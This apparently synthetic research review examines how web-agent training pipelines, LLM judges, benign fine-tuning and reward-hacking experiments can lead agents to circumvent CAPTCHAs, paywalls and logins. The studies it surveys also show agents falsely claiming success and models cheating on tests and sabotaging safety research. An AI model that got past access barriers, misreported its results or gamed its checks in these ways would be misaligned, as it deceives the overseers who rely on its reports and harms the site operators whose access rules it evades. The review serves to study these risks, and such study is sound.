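Of these measures, spacing out visits serves the purpose of a rate limit, and switching to another search engine is a permitted alternative. But settings that make a bot check less likely to trigger work against the check, so using them without the site operator's agreement comes close to circumvention. The developers' software applies these settings, not the model. An agent trained on such runs would see pages that opened normally and would learn nothing about bot checks. Some of its training data might still come from sites that would have turned away an openly automated visitor.

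After collection, Sun and colleagues delete only the runs that stayed blocked. They keep runs in which the agent got past an initial block by retrying, and treat them as valid. The paper doesn't distinguish between waiting out a rate limit, as the site's operator intends, and reloading a page until the agent gets through a bot check.

Sun and colleagues sensibly delete the blocked runs so that a failure in their data reflects a mistake by the agent rather than an obstacle on the site. But a developer who used the same rule to choose training runs for an agent would keep every run in which the agent circumvented a barrier.

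### When deleting blocked runs makes a difference

In the earlier example of 100 runs that meet a paywall, the success filter kept 30, including ten that circumvented the paywall. If the developers first deleted the 70 runs that stayed blocked, they would end up with the same 30, because the filter discards those 70 anyway. Under the InSTA rule, they would keep none of the 100 if it detected the paywall.

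A training set made only of successes already excludes runs that failed at a barrier, so filtering out runs that met barriers changes the set only if it also removes those that still succeeded.

Online reinforcement learning is different because it also learns from failures. Suppose the developers remove the nine stops from the earlier group of ten runs before comparing scores. The one run that got past the barrier then has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore neither discourages stopping nor rewards circumvention. But if even one ordinary failure remains in the group, the run that got past the barrier still scores above average and is rewarded.

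The pipelines differ mainly in the last column of this table:

| Pipeline | Success judge | Run that stays blocked | Run that gets past a block and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSTA | Llama 3.1 70B | Deleted | Deleted if the block was visible |
| Explorer | GPT-4o | Rejected at a CAPTCHA; can pass at a login during a purchase | Could be kept |
| Weblica, fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Rejected if the judge sees that the task is unfinished | Unclear |
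| Weblica, reinforcement learning | GPT-4o | Should be rare on offline sites | Should be rare on offline sites |
| OSReward | People for the test set, several models for the training set | Deleted | Kept |

Weblica has two rows because its agent was fine-tuned on successful runs before reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning, Kar and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, attempt InSTA tasks and kept the 51,700 runs that GPT-4o judged successful. They attribute failures to agent errors, tasks that no longer matched the site, and timeouts. The paper's main text doesn't say whether they removed runs that met a CAPTCHA and carried on. They also sampled several varied attempts per task to cover more tasks, which makes the training set more likely to include a rare way past a barrier.

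The amplification hypothesis could therefore hold for Explorer and the first stage of Weblica, but neither paper reports how many kept runs had met a barrier. If only a handful among tens of thousands had, their effect on the model could be too small to notice.

### Judges that accept failed runs

All of this assumes the judge can tell success from failure. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing the verdicts of 27 models with human labels on 1,019 runs. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Across all judges, wrongly accepting a failed run was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time and the average judge 52%.

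Judges make this mistake because they rely heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with only 5–7% when they changed which screenshots the judge received. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass.

How much this damages a training set depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If q is the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts, then:

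share of failures among the kept runs = (1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qs]

The table applies this formula to the acceptance rates that Sun and colleagues measured. In their test set, 43% of runs succeeded. The 20% column is closer to a weak agent's success rate on the open web.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among kept runs, if 43% succeed | Failures among kept runs, if 20% succeed |
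|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 14% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 30% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 42% | 68% |

If GPT-4o judged an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time, more than half of the training runs it labeled successful would be failures. GPT-4o judged the runs in Explorer and Weblica, but with different instructions and on different tasks, so the figures don't transfer directly. Kar and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. A strict threshold also helps. In a test on 100 sites, the InSTA judge was right 87% of the time when it gave full confidence that a run had succeeded.

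Developers often use weaker judges to save money. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest round of reinforcement learning needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They trained a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that would produce as many for about $68. Training cut the share of failures it accepted from 40% to 14%, but the share of successes it accepted also fell, from 99% to 87%.

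### What leniency does at a barrier

The OSReward instructions make even a lenient judge less likely to pass a run that correctly stops at a barrier. They tell the judge to fail any run that stays blocked, for example by a login wall, CAPTCHA or paywall, even if the agent behaved logically. A truthful report of a login wall gives the judge the evidence it needs to apply this rule, evidence that is missing from the report of an agent that never gets past the login but claims to have finished.

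Of 100 hypothetical runs that end at a login wall, suppose 80 report it honestly and 20 falsely claim success. If the judge accepts false claims at the rate at which GPT-4o accepted failures in general, about six of them pass, and none of the honest reports do. The training set then contains about six examples of lying about a barrier and none of reporting it. A lenient judge could therefore teach an agent to misreport blocks, which is a different problem from circumventing them. None of these studies measured that effect. A rule like InSTA's would remove the false claims as well, if it detected the login wall.

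A better judge would reject the six false claims but, under these instructions, would still accept circumvention. OSReward also requires an answer to come from the agent's own interaction with the environment, so a correct answer from memory fails. At a paywall, this rule stops an agent from passing with a lucky guess, but it doesn't require the agent to have had permission to read the page where it found the answer.

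Sun and colleagues also had the judges rate successful runs for "alignment", meaning whether the agent avoided side effects that the user hadn't asked for. This rating may miss circumvention, because the judges' instructions concern changes to the user's own data and settings and breaches of the user's explicit constraints, and getting past a site's CAPTCHA need not involve either. The judges were also poor at rating alignment. The best scored 58.7%, while giving every run the same rating would score 50%.

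### Stopping as a missing action

Explorer is the one pipeline here whose judge explicitly accepts some runs that halt at a login, but the models trained on its data probably don't learn to halt there. GPT-4o could choose a "stop" action during data collection. The prompt for the smaller models that Pahuja and colleagues then trained offers only going to an address, searching Google, clicking, typing, selecting and scrolling. The dataset also probably contains few or no recorded stops, because its counts for these six kinds of action add up to about 725,000, close to its 720,000 screenshots.

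The smaller models therefore learn to fill a cart and reach the checkout, but not to stop when the login page appears. Their behavior there depends on their earlier training and on the actions still available to them, all of which continue the task. Adding runs that stop correctly would achieve little unless the developers also gave the models a way to stop.

The agents in OSReward have a way to stop. On Windows and Ubuntu they can declare a task impossible, and on the web they can stop and return an answer. But if they stopped because of a persistent block, the judge must still fail the run, so they get no credit even when stopping was correct.

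Agents that learn from stored experience can have the same gap. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's model unchanged and trains a memory module that supplies it with compressed records of earlier runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the module only on successful runs, 23,438 in total.

Developers often exclude barriers from evaluation too. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks blocked by CAPTCHAs or human verification before they compared methods. Pahuja and colleagues left 21 of 104 tasks out of their main test on live websites because the sites had denied access. Kar and colleagues report that the evaluation of Microsoft's web agent Fara-7B allows up to five retries per task and discards failures blamed on the environment. These exclusions make comparisons between agents fairer, since a site may block one run and admit the next. However, an agent could become more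 likely to get past CAPTCHAs, or less likely to report them, without any change in its score.

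## SCOPE and related studies: agents trained only on completed tasks

Training on ordinary successes, in which the agent never meets a barrier, might still teach it to carry on where it should stop. Several studies have tested something close to this by comparing how often a model refuses or avoids harmful actions before and after training on ordinary tasks. In two studies from 2025, refusals often fell sharply. A 2026 study, however, found almost no change after training on successes alone, and a large improvement once the researchers added 81 refusals to the training data.

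### Three kinds of training run

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe SCOPE, a computer-use agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on SATraj-OS, their set of 2,740 runs.

Most of the set is made up of 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks. Language models wrote 4,344 tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet column, and a program to check each result. Each program had to give no credit to the untouched starting state, full credit to a correct result and less than full credit to near misses. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted the tasks, and Kang and colleagues kept its successful runs, except those with faults such as invalid commands or endless repetition.

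In another 460 runs, the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes the task. To collect them, Kang and colleagues took working tasks and added one avoidable danger to each, such as a deceptive pop-up, a note containing malicious instructions or an imitation of an official website. A detector checked every action, and a compliance filter rejected any run with a forbidden step, even if the agent later undid the damage. An agent that lands on the imitation site, for example, has to go to the real one and finish there, much as an agent at a paywall might look for an open copy.

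The remaining 81 runs are refusals, which Kang and colleagues selected by hand. In each, the agent declines a harmful instruction or stops because there is no safe way to finish. These runs are the closest in the set to correct stops, and they make up only 3% of it.

### What the refusals changed

Kang and colleagues measured ordinary competence on OSWorld, which has 361 desktop tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, which has 300 tasks in which an agent can do harm while following a harmless instruction. The attack-avoidance rate is the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which the agent doesn't do the harm. To find out what each kind of run contributes, they fine-tuned separate models on different mixtures for the same number of steps. They then trained the full-mixture model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only task completion.

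| Training | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Completed tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Completed tasks and avoided hazards | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Completed tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Completed tasks and a larger share of refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three kinds | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

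Training on completed tasks alone made the agent clearly more competent but hardly safer. It avoided hazards in about 5 more of the 300 tasks, which could be chance. The 460 runs with avoided hazards helped a little. Adding the 81 refusals to those two groups raised avoidance by 53 points.

The milder hypothesis, that a success filter does not teach an agent when to stop, fits this pattern better than amplification does. Avoidance did not fall after success-only training, and Kang and colleagues raised it by adding refusals without removing any successful runs. Their explanation is that training for task completion gives an agent no positive examples of when to stop.

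However, the experiment could hardly have detected amplification, because the untrained model already did the harm in 95% of the OS-BLIND tasks and had little room to get worse. The ordinary tasks also contained no planted hazards, so the 2,199 successes probably included few harmful shortcuts for the training to reinforce. Training on successes from the live web, where some agents had got past CAPTCHAs, could have a different effect.

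The runs also came from Qwen3.7-Plus, which makes this distillation rather than self-training. Qwen3.7-Plus avoided the harm in 5% of OS-BLIND tasks, the same as the student before training, so copying it was unlikely to change the student's rate much.

Adding refusals to the training data lowered task success. The model trained on completed tasks and on runs that avoided hazards solved 53.19% of OSWorld, while the model also trained on refusals solved 49.72%, a difference of about a dozen tasks. When Kang and colleagues replaced the runs that avoided hazards with more refusals, success fell to 43.21% and avoidance hardly changed. An agent trained on too many refusals apparently gives up on tasks it could have finished. Runs that demonstrate a safe way to continue seem to counteract this, which suggests that training data for barriers needs examples of permitted alternatives as well as of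 correct stops.

### Reinforcement learning on success alone

The last row of the table gives some evidence on whether an agent that has learned to stop continues to do so. In the phase it covers, the agent made eight attempts at each task sampled from a pool of 961 new ones. OSWorld success rose by more than 4 points, while avoidance fell by 2 points, or about six tasks.

Most of the caution survived a phase that never rewarded it, which is fairly good news for developers. But the 961 tasks were all ordinary ones that the agent could finish safely, so giving up was always a mistake. The training therefore never penalised a correct stop, as training can when an agent meets a login wall. The phase also made only very small adjustments to the model, over at most 100 rounds.

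*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on an agent's own experience. The agent attempts thousands of generated tasks and learns from its successes and from corrected versions of its failures. A program determines whether an attempt succeeded by checking only the final state of the computer. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the larger version of EvoCUA solves 56.73% of OSWorld and avoids 2.30% of the attacks in OS-BLIND. Both scores were measured after training, so they don't show whether training made the agent less cautious or whether it was already that way.

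### What OS-BLIND can and cannot measure

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks that each start with a harmless instruction. In 159 of them the danger is in the environment, such as a link that leads to a phishing site. In the other 141 the agent causes harm by carrying out the task, such as forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords. None of the twelve categories covers CAPTCHAs, paywalls or rate limits. Logins appear mainly as traps. The largest category, with 64 tasks, is about fake pages that collect credentials. An agent that learned to distrust such pages would not necessarily stop at a genuine login that it had no permission to use.

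The benchmark counts harm only if it happens. An agent passes if it opens a phishing page but enters nothing, or if it gets stuck before it can do any damage. Ding and colleagues saw this with OpenCUA-72B, whose slightly better scores in two categories seemed to come from confused, hallucinated steps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their avoidance rate does not distinguish a refusal from a safe completion or a failure. Refusals probably explain much of SCOPE's gain, since the refusal examples produced it, but the share is unknown.

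Ding and colleagues also measure an "attempted rate", the share of tasks in which the agent goes ahead, without explicitly refusing, in at least one of three runs. It was 100% for every open-source agent they tested working alone. Kang and colleagues don't report this rate for SCOPE, though it would help.

Ding and colleagues also found that safety behaviour appears mostly in the first few steps of a run. But an agent often meets a login or CAPTCHA halfway through a task that looked harmless at the start. So an agent that refuses a request to break into an account might still try to get past a login without permission twenty steps into a shopping task.

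### Harmless demonstrations and lost refusals

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects than Kang and colleagues did. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on demonstrations of web navigation and, separately, on demonstrations of tasks solved by writing code. They also fine-tuned two commercial models on the code demonstrations. The demonstrations came from existing datasets of harmless tasks, not from the models' own successes.

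The agents then received harmful tasks from two tests. WebDojo has 63 web tasks, such as buying illegal goods or uploading illegal files, on seven simulated sites. RedCode-Exec has 2,085 coding tasks, such as deleting critical system files.

| Model | Test | Refusals, before → after | Harmful tasks carried out, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 32% → 8% | 24% → 62% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 3% → 5% | 27% → 54% |
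| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3% → 13% | 14% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 15% → 3% | 43% → 66% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 14% → 1% | 63% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 6% → 3% | 58% → 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 40% → 37% | 30% → 42% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 20% → 3% | 50% → 78% |

All the agents carried out harmful tasks more often after training. On the web, only Llama refused fewer tasks, although Hahm and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as consistent too. GLM's refusals rose from two of the 63 tasks to three, and Qwen's from two to eight, so lost refusals cannot explain the increase in harm for those two models. They had probably become better at operating websites, since their success on ordinary web tasks also rose, from 5% to 17% for GLM and from 3% to 7% for Qwen.

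The agents' prompts may also have kept refusals low. The prompt for web tasks included instructions to "try your best not to reject user's demand" and to solve every problem they met. An agent with those instructions would probably be less likely to stop at a login too, however it was trained.

Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to the first words of a reply. All of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model was much more likely to start its reply with an action. When they forced every reply to begin with "I can't", Llama refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22% to 10%.

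Their proposed fix, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. A language model suggests five openings at a time, and the researchers test each on a few harmful and harmless tasks. The best ones guide the next suggestions, for 20 rounds in all. The winning openings raised refusals by an average of 68 points on the web and 45 on code, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. PING leaves the trained model unchanged, so developers can add it after training. However, it searches for openings that make the agent refuse harmful instructions, so it might do little when a harmless instruction leads to a barrier.

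### Learning from the agent's own experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems closer to self-training. One is Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether its answers prove correct when a program runs them. They tested models before and after this process on 160 requests for malicious code. A 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 31.3% of the requests (50) before and 0.6% (one) after. The refusal rate of a 14-billion-parameter version fell from 32.5% to 5.0%.

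The decline was smaller on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests to chat models, where the share of safe replies fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points across four models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. They stress that this happened even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

They suggest that safety training is often shallow and easily worn away, and that repeatedly rewarding an agent for reaching a goal makes it neglect constraints. They did not test either explanation. One model's share of safe HarmBench replies had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and a short final round of safety training raised it to 62.75%.

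Stored experience can also change an agent's behaviour without any training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from its earlier work, then gave it those notes. Its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%.

In a simulated customer-service job, a different agent saved its past decisions with the customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and soon gave unsafe answers to far more of the ten test questions. This looks more like amplification than anything in SCOPE, because the stored record included a bad decision that had earned a reward. However, this is a single simulated history, and the agent used its memory rather than being retrained.

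### Harmful requests remain recognisable

The closest follow-up from 2026 concerns chat models, not agents. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

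The effect on refusals depended on the kind of data. Three datasets of general instructions and answers weakened refusals in most cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose from under 1% to between 34% and 59% with a light form of fine-tuning, and higher still with fine-tuning of the whole model. Two datasets of narrow tasks, school mathematics and medical questions, changed little except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics set raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

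Cao and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal states and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions. At the final position before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of that separation, and the others kept 87%. The models still held the information that a request is harmful, but fine-tuning had weakened it at the point where they start to answer.

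If agents work in the same way, this could explain why 81 refusals had such a large effect in SCOPE. The examples would only need to connect the agent's existing representation of harm with stopping. Hahm and colleagues found a hint of such a representation in their web agents, whose internal states still responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools" even when the agents complied. Nobody has checked whether agents also represent that they lack permission to pass a login. If they don't, a few examples of stopping might have much less effect.

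### Why the results differ

The starting level is probably part of the explanation. SCOPE's base model avoided only 5% of the attacks, so success-only training could have lowered that by at most 5 percentage points. The coding models that Shao and colleagues tested refused about a third of malicious requests before training, so their refusal rate could fall much further. In Hahm and colleagues' web test, the one model that began with a substantial refusal rate lost most of it, while the two that began at 3% refused slightly more afterward.

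But a high refusal rate before training doesn't guarantee a large fall. GPT-4o-mini started with the highest refusal rate in Hahm and colleagues' code test, and it fell by only 3 points. Several of Cao and colleagues' chat models refused nearly everything and still did after training on mathematics or medicine.

The tests also differ. The 2025 studies mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise than OS-BLIND's harmless instructions with hidden dangers. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the OS-BLIND instructions to be openly malicious, agents carried out far fewer of the tasks. Success-only training may therefore have weakened SCOPE's refusals of openly harmful requests without changing its OS-BLIND score. Kang and colleagues don't report a test that would reveal this.

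The data and the training procedure may also matter. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models were fine-tuned on different sets of agent data, including the public tool-use dataset ToolACE. Their scores on general safety tests fell by similar amounts, but they differed in how much they misbehaved as agents. When the data had been generated without prompting for bad actions, the amount of misbehaviour depended on which model had generated the data. Kang and colleagues also adjusted their model in smaller steps than Hahm and colleagues did, but went through the data three times, while Hahm and colleagues went through theirs once.

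Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each training run three times with different random seeds, and compliance varied by up to 26 points for the same model and data. Kang and colleagues list a single seed for their fine-tuning. The 53-point effect of the refusals is too large to dismiss as chance, but the small differences between the other mixtures could change with a different seed.

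### A self-trained agent at CAPTCHAs

One result in Shao and colleagues' study involves an actual access barrier. They tested SEAgent, a computer-use agent that Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SEAgent*, 2025) trained on its own attempts in five desktop applications. One model sets tasks of increasing difficulty, and another judges every step. Training reinforces the steps that helped and discourages those that led to failure or repetition. In the final version, the agent also learns from successful runs by copies that each specialised in one application. Its success rate on the five applications rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

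The safety test was part of RiOSWorld, which Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) designed to measure risky behaviour on a virtual computer. In one of its categories, the agent encounters a reCAPTCHA, a widely used CAPTCHA from Google, and trying to pass it without a human's authorisation counts as unsafe. A language model judges whether the agent intended the unsafe act, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded.

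SEAgent's overall rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. At phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, and the agent no longer refused harmful instructions as it sometimes had before. At reCAPTCHAs the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Taken at face value, these results mean that learning from its own attempts made the agent more dangerous in general but less likely to get past a CAPTCHA.

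But the CAPTCHA figures rest on very few cases. Shao and colleagues used 140 cases in ten categories. The two CAPTCHA percentages don't fit the same small number of cases, so the number scored must have changed between the tests. The program counts completed actions, so the trained agent may have tried less often or failed more often. Its practice tasks were in desktop software, which gave it less incentive to improve at CAPTCHAs than training that rewarded finishing tasks behind them.

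## Reward-hacking experiments: whether workarounds spread and whether deleting them is enough

SEAgent practised in desktop programs and met CAPTCHAs only in a test, so its behaviour on them depended on what carried over from other tasks. Researchers have studied this kind of carry-over more closely for reward hacking, mainly in coding, where a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Their experiments test whether a model that learns one workaround tries others elsewhere, and some also test whether deleting every visible hack from the training data prevents this. None of the experiments involves a login or a paywall.

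### From flattery to other shortcuts

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that used the same loop as self-training. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer got the top score. In one set, the model scored by agreeing with the user's stated opinion. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered 400 questions five times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each question.

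The researchers then tested the model on four other sets of tasks with different opportunities to hack, including a code-selection task and an email assistant. The model hacked 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for code selection.

The scoring ignored the notes that the model wrote before each answer. After training, the notes more often covered what the user believed and how someone would grade the answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that this reasoning is what carried over, because it helps with hacking in many settings. A web agent with a similar shift would reason more about what the judge will accept, including on sites it never trained on.

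However, every training question in this experiment rewarded a hack, and the hacks were so easy that the model sometimes chose one without trying to. In separate tests, fine-tuning on honest answers also raised hacking in most settings, which resembles the loss of refusals after training on harmless tasks. Taylor, Chua and colleagues later fine-tuned models on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks (*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, 2025). Those models also used new hacks, and some began to misbehave more broadly.

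### Cheating on code and misbehaving elsewhere

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a much wider spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to later replications, the researchers told Claude models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through training on invented documents. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where cheating earned the reward. The models learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

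One remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to state in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the other misbehaviour did not appear. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it behaves badly in general, whereas a model that cheats with permission learns only that this shortcut is allowed.

Three groups have since run similar experiments on models with downloadable weights: Golechha, Black and Bloom, in the UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026); Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026); and Jose and Stastny, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). All three got models to reward-hack, but their other findings disagree.

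| Study | Models | How the models knew of the hacks | Wider misbehaviour | Permission in the training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Prompt or documents | Strong, in many tests | Prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Mostly in two tests | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Found them during training | Almost none | Tested only a ban |
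| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, some also documents | Clear increase | Prevented it |

In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, misbehaviour varied widely between tests. One of their most misaligned models, a small Olmo model, framed a human colleague for breaking the rules in 65% of trials, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on each of the other three tests.

Yudelson and Ivanov used the most varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the hacks themselves. The hacking carried over to some new environments. One of these let the model take more processors than it was allowed, the closest any of these tests comes to an access barrier. A model hacked more and more in this environment as its training on other tasks went on, though mostly by doing calculations before timing began rather than by taking processors. In other environments, the models tried one idea and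 gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to cheat.

Partway through training, the researchers also added an emphatic instruction never to hack. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, because the training still rewarded it. An instruction to stop at logins could fail in the same way if an agent gets more reward for ignoring it.

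Jose and Stastny's results support the value of permission. Their models hacked in nearly every attempt by the end of training, but with permission in the prompt, they then scored about as well on tests of misbehaviour as models that had never hacked. They also trained a model on 56,000 invented texts that described hacking as a useful way to find flaws, but permission in this form didn't help. The model's answers endorsed this view, yet after learning to hack it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the texts. A model's answers about workarounds are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from using them.

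Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from permission, but they tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters. They also later suspected that one of their training settings had reduced wider misbehaviour, which would have left less for permission to prevent.

### A few kept hacks

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the hacks passed through an ordinary success filter. The task is a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can alter both its solution file and the file that checks it, so the official result can differ from the true one, and the researchers can compare the two.

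Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the kept attempts and then used reinforcement learning, which again rewarded passing the check.

Just after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever hacked. During reinforcement learning, several began to do so within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked in 96% of attempts. The same model did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack with or without it.

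The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model cheated in a different way there, so it had learned something broader than one specific trick.

In the earlier login example, circumventions made up only 3 of 481 kept runs, or 0.6%, but Khalifa and colleagues' result suggests that even so few could matter if reinforcement learning follows. A developer who tested the agent after fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning could easily miss the problem. The proportion still matters. In a further test with 2,000 examples and smaller models, hacking appeared later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. Every puzzle also gave the model a chance to hack, whereas an agent on the web might meet a barrier in only a few of its tasks.

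When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the hacks before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked at any point during reinforcement learning. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles properly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

### Honest solutions that taught hacking

Deletion failed in an experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They used simple coding problems that each came with one incorrect test, so a model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. Azarbal and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

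1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message, telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, picked ones without hacks, and used another model to find any hacks that remained. They also inspected the answers by hand and caught two or three hacks that the model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
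3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed, as if it had written them without any encouragement.

The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same type. It hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks with the system prompt left in. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on the honest solutions and left the system prompt in, hacking fell.

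The paper's explanation is that the filter removed the hacks but not the reasoning that leads to them. Of the kept solutions, 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one solution, the model wrote that it could work around the incorrect expectations if required, then solved the problem properly. Fine-tuning reinforces the reasoning along with the solution. Without the system prompt, the model learns to reason this way about ordinary problems too.

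Inoculation prompting does the opposite, including the encouragement to hack during training and removing it afterwards, so the model can learn to hack only when told that it may. In both cases, what the model learns from a run depends on the prompt paired with that run during training.

Azarbal and colleagues also tested whether the runs carried a hidden signal that only a copy of the same model would pick up. They trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the system prompt left in, so a hidden signal cannot be the whole explanation. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would have been a more direct test, but they did not run it.

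The effect may be narrow. The researchers confirmed it only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models reward-hack today.

### Why deletion works in some experiments and not others

One likely reason is that Khalifa and colleagues did not encourage o4-mini to cheat and trained on summaries of its reasoning, so the attempts left after deletion probably contained little thinking about hacks. Qwen2.5-7B also didn't discover the hack through reinforcement learning alone, so deletion only had to prevent it from learning a new habit.

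In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Qwen3-4B discovered a hack on its own, which was to replace the function that checked its solutions to coding problems. After training, it hacked in 79% of attempts. When the researchers used a perfect detector to drop every hack before the model could learn from it, the rate was 0.9%. But the model kept trying to replace the checker, and did so more often as training went on.

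The detector flagged a run only if its solution was wrong, so a run that replaced the checker and also solved the problem stayed in the training data. Similarly, a web agent might try to get past a paywall, fail, and then find an open copy. A rule that deletes only successful circumventions would keep this run, and the agent would learn from the attempt as well as from the permitted alternative.

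Real detectors also make mistakes. In the same experiments, a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified hacks with only about 50% accuracy during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes models that still hack after filtering, almost always in ways the filter cannot detect. Filtering on the model's reasoning may not be enough either, because Golechha and colleagues found that in some runs the model wrote about solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway.

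Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested filtering training data for agents. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting files or closing accounts. They had this model write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the rest.

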